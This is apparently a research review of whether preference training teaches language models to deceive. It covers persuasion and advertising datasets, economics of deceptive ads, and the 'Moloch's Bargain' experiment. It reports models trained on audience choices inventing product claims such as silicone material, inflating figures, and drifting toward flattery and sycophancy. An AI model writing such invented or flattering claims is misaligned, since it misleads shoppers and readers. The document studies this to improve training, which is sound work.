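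Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) asked about style more directly in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*. They had language models rewrite news excerpts, debate remarks and appeals for donations to sound more or less persuasive. For each of 2,697 pairs, three annotators with arts or humanities degrees decided which text used more persuasive language, and by how much. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61, far higher than in Liang and colleagues' study, where people judged texts against categories of misleading speech. The tasks differ a lot, but people apparently find it easier to recognise persuasive language than to agree on how it misleads.

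Pauli and colleagues define persuasive language as a style that aims to influence the reader, even if it is unsound or fails. They didn't ask whether the texts were accurate or changed anyone's mind.

### Advertisements, headlines and tweets

The closest match to the phone-case example comes from Japanese advertising. For *AdParaphrase v2.0* (2025), Murakami, Zhang and colleagues had language models and crowd workers reword real advertisements. Five workers voted on whether each new version meant the same as the original. The researchers discarded versions that failed, which left 16,460 pairs, and asked ten workers per pair which text was more attractive. The guidelines suggested that workers consider, among other things, which text was more clickable and which was easier to understand.

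This is the only one of the six collections in which people checked that both texts made the same claims. However, they compared the new text with the old one and not with the product, so the check would not catch a false claim that appeared in both.

The paraphrase check was also fairly loose. Workers accepted "The industry's lowest prices" and "Top-class low prices in the industry" as paraphrases, but at least in English translation, a shop with low but not the lowest prices could truthfully use only the second. Workers preferred this more modest version by seven votes to three.

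Researchers can also ask about attractiveness and accuracy separately. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Diversity and Quality in Ad Text Generation* (2025), raters chose the more attractive advertisement under one set of instructions and judged consistency under another. Under the consistency instructions, raters treat anything common sense would supply as already included in the text. This avoids pointless objections, but a rater who assumes that phone cases are usually silicone might accept that material even if the advertisement invented it.

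Other collections record what people did. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, published 32,487 tests that the American website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. The site showed each visitor one of several combinations of headline and image for the same article, and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Because visitors were assigned at random, a difference in click rates can normally be attributed to the wording or the image. However, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, reported that a caching fault had probably spoiled the randomisation in 7,004 of the tests, or 22%, and advised other researchers to exclude them.

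Upworthy's readers clicked on headlines before they had seen the articles, so their clicks can't reflect whether a headline described its article fairly.

The largest collection uses likes. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) searched 180 million tweets from company accounts and found about 1.57 million pairs that came from the same account within 45 days, had similar content and differed clearly in their number of likes. Nobody assigned these tweets to readers at random. In the biggest group, of about 700,000 pairs, the two tweets could also carry different images, so some of the likes may well have been for the image. The software that measured how similar the texts were could also have matched tweets that gave different facts about the same product.

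| Texts | Who judged | What decided the winner | Check on truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments from debate websites | Five crowd workers per pair | Which is more convincing | None; workers were told not to judge the truth of the proposition |
| IBM's arguments | About 16 crowd workers per pair | Which most people would prefer | None |
| Rewritten news, debate and chat texts | Three humanities graduates per pair | Which uses more persuasive language | None |
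| Japanese advertisements | Ten crowd workers per pair | Which is more attractive | None, but other workers checked that the meaning matched |
| Upworthy headlines and images | Visitors to the site | Clicks | None |
| Company tweets | Twitter users | Likes | None |

### What tends to win

Murakami and colleagues looked for features that distinguish winning advertisements, using the 3,570 pairs in which at least eight of the ten workers chose the same text. They measured how strongly each feature was associated with winning with phi, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. If the counts are evenly balanced, a phi of 0.5 means the text with more of the feature wins three times out of four.

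Workers' preferences were most strongly associated with brackets (phi = 0.91), which Japanese advertisers use to highlight key information. Phi was 0.79 for more specific wording, though only 186 pairs differed in specificity. It was 0.50 for longer text and 0.25 for more predictable wording. The number of adjectives made no detectable difference. These figures come from pairs on which workers largely agreed. Agreement across the whole collection was slight, so the associations are presumably weaker there.

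The workers' preference for specific wording matters most for the phone case. In these pairs, both texts were supposed to make the same offer, so workers were rewarding a clearer description of it. A model with good notes can meet this preference honestly by writing "a raised edge around the camera" instead of "great protection", but if its notes are thin, it can only become more specific by making something up.

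Readers seem to prefer negative headlines. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 Upworthy tests and found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", would raise an average headline's click rate from about 1.39% to 1.42%. The study came out before the correction to the archive, so it probably includes some of the faulty tests.

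An effect this small for a single headline can still matter under heavy selection, which Upworthy applied. Its process was a form of best-of-N selection in which people wrote the drafts. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, tested the most promising ones, and usually published a winner.

Withholding information can also win clicks. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, describe two headlines for an article about Batman. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" drew clicks from 1.20% of readers, while the version that named Batman and his post-traumatic stress disorder drew 0.27%. One pair is weak evidence, especially since Jung and An picked it partly because language models got it wrong. Still, the winning headline contains no false statement and tells the reader less, and a rater asked to choose the more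 informative headline would surely choose the other one.

Jung and An's main experiment shows that it matters a lot whether a developer uses clicks or opinions. They asked a language model with 8 billion parameters which of two headlines it would click. It picked the one that had drawn more clicks in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs, barely better than chance, and it favoured headlines phrased as questions, which attract fewer clicks. After training on earlier click records, the same model was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model without that training, was right 72.1% of the time.

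These were pairs with a clear winner. When the trained model had to pick the best of all the headlines in a test, about four, it succeeded 46% of the time. Jung and An compared models with readers and didn't test what people believe they would click. However, *LOLA* (2024) describes a survey that asked people to pick the catchier of two Upworthy headlines with significantly different click rates, and concludes that the task is hard even for humans. A developer who replaces clicks with somebody's guess about clicks is probably changing what the model learns, not just adding noise.

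Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed preference data for general-purpose assistants and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. In advertising, the user would be the shop owner. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites this result as evidence that human judgments contribute to sycophancy.

Reward models can also learn preferences that their raters don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) tested this by editing responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The preference models tested chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and often disagreed with people's choices. A trained model may therefore write long, flattering or vague text even if its raters didn't prefer it. The result for vagueness also contrasts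 with the advertisement workers' preference for specific wording, so a bias found in chatbot answers may not carry over to advertisements.

### Missing a falsehood or tolerating it

Suppose raters keep choosing the silicone draft. They may not realise that the material is invented, or they may realise it and like the advertisement anyway. The data would look the same in both cases, but the remedies are different. Raters who can't see the falsehood need the owner's notes or, better, the phone case itself. More information won't help if raters don't mind the falsehood, so a developer would have to change the instructions or the reward.

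A simple experiment could show whether raters choose false drafts because they don't know the claims are false or because they tolerate false claims. A researcher would give the same pairs to two groups of raters and tell only one group which claims were false. Ignorance would be the main problem if the informed group turned against the false drafts, and tolerance if it kept choosing them. None of the six collections includes this comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

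Readers decide whether to click on a headline before they open the article, so even those who care a great deal about accuracy have little basis for judging it. Some might also click on a headline they suspect of exaggerating, so clicks may partly reflect tolerance for exaggeration.

A confident tone can hide errors from people who are looking for them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and raters were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive ones. These raters had been asked about errors, so they probably missed them rather than ignored them. Adding a question about accuracy therefore won't fully solve the problem if a persuasive style makes mistakes harder to see.

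The comment about 112,000 deaths is more ambiguous. Workers may have believed the number, or they may have doubted it but followed the instruction not to judge truth. Their written reasons show that they valued the presence of a statistic, but not whether they believed it.

The advertising data show that people can notice changes in meaning when asked. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.44 when workers judged whether two advertisements meant the same, and 0.17 when they judged which was more attractive. Toledo and colleagues found a similar contrast, with agreement of 0.69 on which side an argument took and 0.10 on whether a friend should use it in a speech. These comparisons are rough because the tasks differ, but they suggest that a developer could collect judgments about what a text claims at least as reliably as judgments about its quality.

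Murakami and colleagues removed the versions of each advertisement that had changed its meaning before they asked workers which version was more attractive. Their results therefore don't show whether workers would have penalized an attractive version for adding a made-up claim.

Evidence also suggests that raters care about truth. Sharma and colleagues found that both truthfulness and agreement with the user made a response more likely to win. That fits the tests by Shapira and colleagues, in which reward models usually scored correction at least as highly as agreement. In a sample of 200 reasons from the debate comments, Habernal and Gurevych found that workers often praised facts, examples and outside sources. Workers also marked down arguments that made no sense, and one that called for killing all politicians.

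I find it hard to read these reasons as the work of people who don't care about accuracy.

Raters seem to reward the signs of accuracy they can see on the page, such as citations and statistics, whether or not these are genuine.

### The rater's condition

A rater's choices may also depend on the state she is in. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress or distressing work can shift what people prefer. For instance, someone who labels violent material in the morning may judge chatbot answers differently in the afternoon. In their model, the chance that a rater picks a draft depends on her state, and the data reflect an average over all the states raters were in.

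Suppose attentive raters choose the silicone draft 40% of the time and exhausted raters choose it 60% of the time. If exhausted raters supply three-quarters of the judgments, the silicone draft wins 55% of comparisons. Collecting ten times as many judgments from the same workplace would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't move it toward 40%. Checking whether raters agree might not expose the problem either, because people who work under the same conditions may lean the same way.

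Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five testable predictions, an audit procedure and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. Testing some of the predictions requires data that only developers have. They also acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference ranking. They want to look for an intense kind of emotional validation. Nobody has yet shown that tired or distressed raters are more likely to accept a false product claim, though it sounds plausible.

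### From a preference to a trained habit

Even a strong pattern in raters' choices isn't enough to predict what a model will learn from them. Murakami and colleagues trained a Japanese language model with 22 billion parameters on comparisons between paraphrases, using direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs without a separate reward model. Workers found 31.5% of the model's faithful rewrites more attractive before this stage and 84.4% afterwards.

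The workers preferred longer texts, and the average length of the model's texts grew from 24 characters to 42, although the advertising platform's limit was 30. Brackets had the strongest association with winning a comparison, but the share of the model's texts with brackets fell from 48.5% to 37%.

The training also unintentionally lowered the share of rewrites that kept the original meaning, from 90.5% to 70.5%, and from 94% to 62.5% in a larger model. Raters can't have taught the models to change the meaning by choosing unfaithful versions, because the training comparisons came from texts that workers had accepted as paraphrases. A rewrite can change the meaning without making a false claim, for example by dropping a detail. The extra length suggests that the models were adding material, but the study has no count of how many additions were untrue.

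Preference training can also fail to teach what the pairs reward. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on examples of persuasive arguments. They then trained it on pairs of arguments, where the winner was the one that had measurably changed its readers' beliefs more. In an experiment with 835 Americans and ten political questions, the training on examples made the model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. The preference stage added 0.03, which was not a significant gain. Its learning rate was at least ten times lower than any the researchers tried for the training on examples, which may explain why it had so little effect.

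## What advertising research finds about liking, buying and being informed

A shopper can like an advertisement, buy because of it and learn something true from it, but none of these guarantees the others. Researchers have measured each many times but seldom all three in the same study, so comparing them requires several kinds of evidence.

### Judging persuasiveness and being persuaded

Campaign designers often show people a few draft messages, ask which is the most convincing and run the winner. This is close to asking a rater for a pairwise preference. In 2018 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message that people rated as more persuasive was the more effective one in 58% of pairs, not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between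 the messages' ranks on the two measures was −0.05.

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The Relationship Between the Perceived and Actual Effectiveness of Persuasive Messages*, pooled 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, and concluded that people's opinions of draft messages are useful. O'Keefe objects that this type of correlation compares people, whereas a designer needs to compare messages. Smokers who already want to quit tend to find any anti-smoking advertisement convincing, and they are also more likely to quit, so the correlation can be positive even if the advertisements have no effect. In a dataset O'Keefe invented to illustrate this, the correlation across people is 0.94, yet the message with the higher average rating has the smaller average effect. He admits making the same mistake in his 2018 review.

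He is right about the statistics. Much of this research concerns health campaigns, though, and people's opinions of a message may predict its effect better when it sells phone cases than when it discourages smoking. Still, a developer who asks raters for "the more persuasive draft" shouldn't assume that the winner will persuade more people, since the model may learn only to sound persuasive.

Measuring readers' attitudes seems to predict a message's effectiveness much better than asking them to judge the message. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares effects within 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, and finds that messages' relative effectiveness is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A belief-change reward is therefore probably a better guide to what readers will do than a panel's opinion. That also makes it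 more effective for training a model to mislead, if misleading readers is what persuades them.

### Liking and sales

Advertisers have also tested whether people buy more after seeing commercials they like. *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project*, by Haley and Baldinger, describes the best-known attempt, completed in 1990 by the Advertising Research Foundation, an American industry body. Researchers began with five pairs of television commercials for packaged goods. In sales tests lasting at least six months, one commercial in each pair had already outsold the other by 8% to 41%. The researchers then interviewed 12,000 to 15,000 people in places where the commercials had not run, to find out which questions' answers would have predicted the better seller.

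Average liking on a five-point scale identified the better-selling commercial 87% of the time. This surprised the advertising industry, where many believed that likeability had little to do with selling. Agreement that the commercial "told me something new about the product" did equally well. But three questions about which brand viewers would choose or buy, when asked only after the commercial, each identified the better seller less than half the time.

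Viewers also answered whether the product performs worse than the commercial claims. Their answers predicted the better seller only 53% of the time, so their suspicion of exaggeration was almost unrelated to sales. None of the questions tested whether viewers' beliefs about the product were correct. A viewer could report learning "something new" from a false claim, such as that a polycarbonate phone case has a silicone shell.

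With only five pairs, a useless measure has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about one of 35 independent useless measures would be expected to have a perfect record. Rossiter and Eagleson (1994), in *Conclusions from the ARF's Copy Research Validity Project*, reanalysed the 35 measures and concluded that the project had overstated the importance of liking. They preferred measures of how far a commercial shifts people's preferences between a first and a second interview. In a later experiment that simulated campaigns for four advertisements for new brands, liking predicted people's attitude to the brand at the initial test, but not after the campaign.

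The project also excluded commercials that sold equally well, so it can't show how often people clearly prefer one of two advertisements when the choice makes no difference to sales.

Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) describes a study with the research firm Ipsos in which 3,000 Americans rated 20 advertisements for 10 brands. Each brand had one advertisement made by people before 2021 and one made by AI from the same brief. On average, the human advertisements scored 11 points above Ipsos's benchmark and the AI ones scored 5 points below it. Viewers could hardly tell them apart, since 13% were at least somewhat confident that an AI advertisement came from AI, and the same share suspected that the human ones did.

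Those scores predict short-term sales, but the study didn't observe actual sales. Syracuse University also reports no measure of whether viewers came away with accurate beliefs. AI did best with straightforward, product-focused briefs and worst with those that called for storytelling or emotion. A plain product brief may leave less room to make things up, but someone would have to check the claims to find out.

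### Content that sells without informing

Real purchases are better evidence of what a choice reward would favour. For *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010), Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues worked with a South African lender that mailed loan offers to 53,194 former clients. The lender randomly varied the letters, including the interest rate, and counted how many clients applied before the deadline, which was 8.5% overall.

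A cut of one percentage point in the monthly interest rate raised applications by about 0.3 percentage points. Several changes that told clients nothing about the price did more:

| Change to the letter | Change in applications, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One example loan instead of four | +0.68 |
| No suggested use for the loan | +0.59 |
| Photo of a woman instead of a man | +0.57 |
| Interest rate shown | +0.25, not significant |
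| Comparison with a competitor's rate | −0.02, not significant |

The photo was worth about as much to the lender as a cut of two percentage points in the monthly rate. On a typical four-month loan of 1,000 rand, that cut would have saved the borrower 80 rand, while the photo saved them nothing. The photo contained no false claim, so a fact-checker would have had no reason to object to it.

Bertrand and colleagues interpret this cautiously. Even with 53,000 letters, they could detect only effects at least as large as that of a rate cut of two or three percentage points, so they may have missed a smaller effect from showing the interest rate. They also had limited success in predicting which features would matter. The clients had borrowed from this lender about four times before on average, so they probably had less to learn from a letter than new customers would.

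Some of the experiment's other results favor honest advertising. Clients responded to better terms. A short deadline, a common pressure tactic, didn't make them apply sooner, and demand rose sharply when the lender gave people six weeks instead of two. Showing the interest rate had no detectable effect on demand, so training a model on applications would have done little to encourage or discourage disclosing it.

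### False claims that pay

In January 2008, Kellogg's began advertising that Frosted Mini-Wheats were "clinically shown to improve kids' attentiveness by nearly 20%". The cereal hadn't changed. In April 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered the company to stop. Rao and Wang (2015), in *Demand for "Healthy" Products*, used household purchase records to study what happened to four products after orders like this one: the cereal, a yogurt, a yogurt drink and a supplement that supposedly fought colds.

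Monthly revenue fell by 12% to 67%. Similar products that shoppers were unlikely to buy instead, such as Quaker Oats for the cereal, had no comparable drop. Rao and Wang estimate that the attentiveness claim brought Kellogg's about $105 million in revenue, while a class-action settlement over it cost $4 million.

These figures may overstate what the lies alone were worth. The orders made national news, so some customers may have left out of anger at being deceived. The percentages also compare later revenue with its earlier peak. But publicity can't explain why the market share of Frosted Mini-Wheats rose while the claim ran, before the press covered the order. The sharpest fall afterwards was among households that had not bought the cereal before the claim began, while loyal customers were more likely to keep buying.

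Parents can't easily check the claim about attentiveness, even after repeated use. Economists call a quality that is this hard for buyers to assess a credence attribute. A seller who makes a false claim about one may never lose a repeat sale because of it. In this case, a regulator corrected the claim.

Advertisements disguised as news reports are a cruder example. Anita Rao's later research, discussed in Nguyen and Bhattacharjy's *Is Acai Your Next Miracle Weight Loss Berry?* (2022), found that they attracted many more new visitors than regular advertisements did. According to Chicago Booth Review's *When Marketers Fudge Facts, Consumers Are Taken In*, transactions on ordinary sites such as Amazon increased after the FTC shut the fake news sites down. The fakes may have been taking time and money away from legitimate products, which would have hurt honest sellers too.

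### Exaggerating the snow

False claims can survive even where customers can check them. Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, compared the snow reports of 437 North American ski resorts with government data from 2004 to 2008. The resorts reported 12% to 23% more snow than the government sources did, even though skiers can see within hours whether reported fresh snow is there.

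Some of that gap could be real, because resorts are built on snowy mountainsides. The difference between weekends and weekdays is stronger evidence of exaggeration. Resorts reported about 22% more new snow at weekends, when more skiers are free to choose where to go, while government measurements showed no significant difference. The weekend effect was larger at resorts without a money-back guarantee, though that difference was only marginally significant. The guarantees typically refunded a lift ticket if the skier took no more than one run, so disappointing a customer could cost the resort the price of the ticket.

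Resorts may not have needed to invent numbers. Staff often measured snow at several points on the mountain, so a marketing department could have reported the mid-slope figure on Wednesday and the summit figure on Saturday. Both figures would be true, but reporting the Saturday one would be paltering if skiers took it as typical. Zinman and Zitzewitz couldn't tell whether resorts did this or staff rounded up.

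It isn't clear that the exaggeration worked. In an earlier version of their paper, Zinman and Zitzewitz (2012) found that an extra inch of snow in a resort's own report went with more visits to its website on weekdays but not at weekends, which suggests that skiers knew when to be sceptical. They think exaggeration may have persisted because its benefits were small but its drawbacks were even smaller.

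In January 2009 a popular phone app made it easier for skiers to post their own snow reports next to the resorts' official ones, sometimes from the chairlift. The resorts' exaggeration then more or less disappeared, with a larger drop at resorts that had good reception. Zinman and Zitzewitz call this evidence suggestive in the published version, since other technology, such as slopeside webcams, was spreading too. But it is consistent with the rest of the evidence, because the app meant that one skier's discovery could reach others before they left home, when previously each had learned the truth after driving to the mountain.

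### Claims that readers supply themselves

An advertisement can also leave a shopper with a false belief that it never states. In 1977, the psychologist Richard Harris played students mock commercials that either stated a claim or only implied it. One told listeners to get through a whole winter without colds and to take Eradicold pills as directed, but it never said that the pills prevent colds. Students often judged such implied claims to be true. Warning them about implications made this less common but did not eliminate it.

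In 1988, Raymond Burke and colleagues compared people who saw potentially misleading claims about ibuprofen painkillers with people who saw true information or no information on the same point. Some of the potentially misleading claims led to more false beliefs than true information or no information did. In one type of claim, an important qualification appeared where readers would probably miss it. For example, an advertisement for a phone case might promise "survives any drop" and add in tiny print that the case was tested on carpet.

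This design is a good model for testing paltering. Researchers can measure the harm directly by asking shoppers who have seen the carpet advertisement whether the case would survive a fall onto concrete, then comparing their answers with those of people who read a plain description. Asking raters whether the advertisement contains a lie invites an argument about the small print. The same test would work for the riot-shield line about polycarbonate.

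### When candour pays

Admitting a weakness can help an advertiser. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis, *Two-Sided Advertising*, combined experiments comparing advertisements that mention only good points with two-sided ones, which also mention something bad. The two-sided advertisements made the advertiser more credible. Their effects on attitudes to the brand were weaker and depended on details such as the amount and importance of the negative information. An earlier meta-analysis by O'Keefe found that two-sided messages are generally more persuasive than one-sided ones when they answer the objection they raise.

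A model that maximises persuasion might well learn to admit small faults, as in an advertisement for a phone case that says, "It adds two millimetres to your phone, but you'll be glad of them." This would be an improvement if the rest of the advertisement were true. But if the next sentence falsely claims that the case is silicone, the admission makes that claim easier to believe, even though admitting a trivial fault is weak evidence of honesty about the important facts.

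Useful information can also sell products. In the Advertising Research Foundation's study, the liked commercials were as likely to be informative as entertaining. Rao and Wang cite research by Pauline Ippolito and Alan Mathios, who found that more people were able to buy healthier products after American regulators lifted a ban on advertising health benefits. Health claims like those that misled cereal buyers can therefore help people when they are true, and banning all such claims would keep useful information from buyers.

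Reputation has a similarly mixed record. Luis Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found in 2010 that an eBay seller's sales went from growing by about 5% a week to shrinking by about 8% after the first negative feedback. That should make sellers careful. But Ginger Jin and Andrew Kato, who bought ungraded baseball cards on eBay for a 2006 study, found that buyers paid more for cards whose sellers made grand claims about quality, though the cards were no better. Feedback hurts a seller only when a buyer recognises the problem and reports it, and judging the condition of a baseball card takes some expertise.

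### Preferring one format and understanding another

People can also prefer the less informative of two texts or pictures when nobody is selling them anything. In 1999 Linda Elting and colleagues showed 34 doctors who ran clinical trials the results of a hypothetical trial and asked whether it should stop for an unplanned analysis. The data came as a table, a pie chart, a bar graph or a display with an icon for each patient. None of the doctors preferred the icons, even though they made the right decision 82% of the time with icons, compared with 68% with tables, 56% with pie charts and 43% with bar graphs.

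This was a small study of an unusual task, but Jessica Ancker and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2006 review of graphics about health risks. Viewers often preferred simple and familiar designs that didn't help them judge quantities accurately. The review also distinguished effects on understanding from effects on behaviour. Graphs that show only the people a hazard affects seem to make the risk look larger and may make viewers more cautious, while graphs that also show the people it doesn't affect may help viewers understand the proportion.

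Training a model on these viewers' preferences would produce familiar charts, and rewarding it for changing behaviour might produce charts that leave out the unaffected people. To get the charts that people understand best, a developer would have to test understanding. The doctors' preference for other formats suggests that expert raters alone wouldn't solve the problem.

### What this predicts for preference feedback

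If a model learns from buyers' choices, a false claim should be most profitable when buyers can't discover the truth before the developer records the reward. Claims about a phone case differ a lot in this respect:

| Claim | When the shopper can check it | A reward that would reflect the check |
|---|---|---|
| "Comes in four colours" | On the product page | Purchases, but not clicks on the advertisement |
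| "Soft silicone" | When the parcel arrives | Purchases minus returns |
| "Survives a two-metre fall" | After a bad fall, if one ever happens | Long-term reviews, and then only partly |
| "Blocks harmful radiation" | Never, by ordinary use | None based on customers alone; it needs a laboratory test |

In the earlier repeat-sales example, the silicone version at first outsold the honest advertisement by 120 cases to 100. Returns could erase that lead sooner than lost repeat sales would. If only deceived customers return their cases, the silicone version falls behind once more than one in six of its buyers return theirs.

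An ordinary preference rater is in a worse position than any of these customers because she never visits the product page, receives the parcel or drops the phone. Advertising research therefore probably understates the problem for models trained on raters' choices, at least when the raters believe what they read.

Sellers also have reasons to be honest that a reward may leave out, such as conscience, professional pride and fear of regulators. Most ski resorts seem to have exaggerated weekend snowfall little or not at all, while perhaps 10% to 15% added half an inch or more. Best-of-N selection could remove that restraint even if only a minority of drafts exaggerated.

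The prediction would be wrong if raters were as sceptical as the weekend skiers seem to have been, because they would then choose exaggerated drafts no more often than honest ones.

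## Experiments that train models on the choices of customers, voters and readers

Researchers can test whether an audience is sceptical enough to keep a model honest by training the model on the audience's choices and comparing its writing before and after. *Moloch's Bargain*, by El and Zou (2025) of Stanford University, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Moloch is a god who supposedly demanded child sacrifice. In a 2014 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander used the name for competition that drives everyone to give up something they value.

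### Training on a simulated audience

El and Zou used real Amazon descriptions of electronic products, biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and news articles. For each kind, they used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. A model turned the product descriptions into sales pitches, the biographies into short campaign speeches, and the articles into social media posts. El and Zou instructed it to be both persuasive and accurate. For example, they told it to write a sales pitch that encourages people to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

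GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 characters. The characters came from a dataset of personas and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two drafts, wrote down some thoughts and picked the draft it would buy from, vote for or like. The draft that most characters picked won.

The researchers then trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing draft and trains the model to imitate the winning one, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict each character's thoughts, in the hope that it will learn which parts of a pitch appealed and which didn't. The researchers applied both methods to two open models with 8 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

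This is a choice reward at low optimisation pressure, roughly that of picking the better of two drafts. The simulated shoppers also couldn't check any claims, because they saw only the pitches and not the product description. They were told that they had come across two products and would buy one. If one pitch mentions silicone and the other doesn't mention a material, a shopper has good reason to think that the first product has an extra feature, so picking it doesn't show that the shopper tolerates lies.

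### How much more often the trained models won

El and Zou report success as an excess win rate, the share of head-to-head choices a model wins minus 50%. A trained model whose pitches win 56% of comparisons with the base model's pitches has an excess win rate of 6 percentage points.

In sales, Llama gained 6.3 points from rejection fine-tuning and 5.9 from text feedback, while Qwen gained only 0.1 and 0.5. In elections, both models gained between 2.4 and 4.9 points. Qwen's largest gain was 7.5 points, from text feedback on social media. The abstract describes Llama's 6.3 points as an "increase in sales", but each shopper had to buy one of the two products, so the experiment can't show that anyone bought more.

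They also checked the result with people, recruiting 40 participants online and keeping the 38 who passed attention tests. Each participant saw about 25 pairs of product descriptions, with one description from the original Llama and the other from Llama trained with text feedback. Asked which description would make them more likely to buy, participants chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, which is very close to the result with simulated shoppers.

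The reported p-value of 0.00016 assumes that all 925 choices are independent, although they concern only 49 products. If people tend to agree about a given pair, the choices provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same pair, for example, the result would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The check also covered only one model, one task and one training method, and it measured people's preferences without testing what they came to believe.

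### What changed in the texts

The invented silicone claim comes from this experiment, although the product was actually a protective case for a Garmin sports watch. The base model's pitch didn't mention a material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it mentioned "soft and flexible silicone material". The product description doesn't mention silicone, so the model had no basis for the claim, though nobody examined the case and it may have been silicone. In a social media example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the post written after text feedback gave the number as 80.

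The researchers counted such faults by having GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, read each message alongside its source and answer a yes-or-no question, which they call a probe. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged, averaged over three runs of each probe.

| Fault | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
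| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Unsupported numbers in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Unsupported numbers on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
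| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Faults became more common everywhere except in Llama's social media posts, where unsupported numbers became less common. Most of the starting rates were low, so small increases look large as percentages. Misrepresentation rose by 57% in Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 flagged pitches in 1,024 to 15. It rose by 14% in Llama after text feedback, from about 23 pitches to 27. Qwen's posts with unsupported numbers nearly tripled, from 17 to 49, while Llama's fell from 80 to 57.

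Llama's social media posts became more popular with the same audience that rewarded Qwen's, so this audience doesn't simply like invented numbers. The covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues implies that whether training increases or reduces a fault depends on what accompanies the fault in the base model's drafts. Perhaps Qwen's livelier posts tended to contain extra numbers and Llama's didn't, though the study doesn't test this.

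### Gains and harms from different models

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales "accompanied by" a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales rose 6.3 points and misrepresentation rose 5.7%. With text feedback, its sales rose 5.9 points and misrepresentation rose 14.0%.

The abstract's election figures also come from different models. The 4.9-point gain came from Llama with text feedback, but the 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures all come from the same model. El and Zou kept these pairings in the abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

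Pairing the figures correctly wouldn't make the findings look consistently milder. The Llama model that gained 4.9 points in elections produced 26.2% more disinformation, which is worse than the abstract suggests. But readers can't learn from the abstract how much dishonesty comes with a given gain.

The paper also reports a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in eight of the ten combinations of model and probe. Each correlation is calculated from at most three points, for the base model and its two trained versions. The base model is at zero on both axes, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed if both trained versions win more and misbehave more.

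### How much of the increase is noise

Sampling error alone could easily turn 9 flagged pitches into 15. Llama's increase looks even weaker in the individual runs. In each of two runs, GPT-4o flagged 26 pitches from the base model and 26 from the model trained with text feedback. The entire 14% rise comes from the third run, in which it flagged 18 from the base model and 28 from the trained one.

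El and Zou also repeated the experiments with a second audience, whose members were defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The untrained models' prompts don't mention the audience, so their fault rates should have stayed about the same. But the untrained Qwen's rate of unsupported numbers on social media was 2.70%, compared with 1.66% with the original audience, and the untrained Llama's was 5.86%, compared with 7.78%. The difference for Llama is nearly as large as the drop that text feedback appeared to cause in that model with the original audience.

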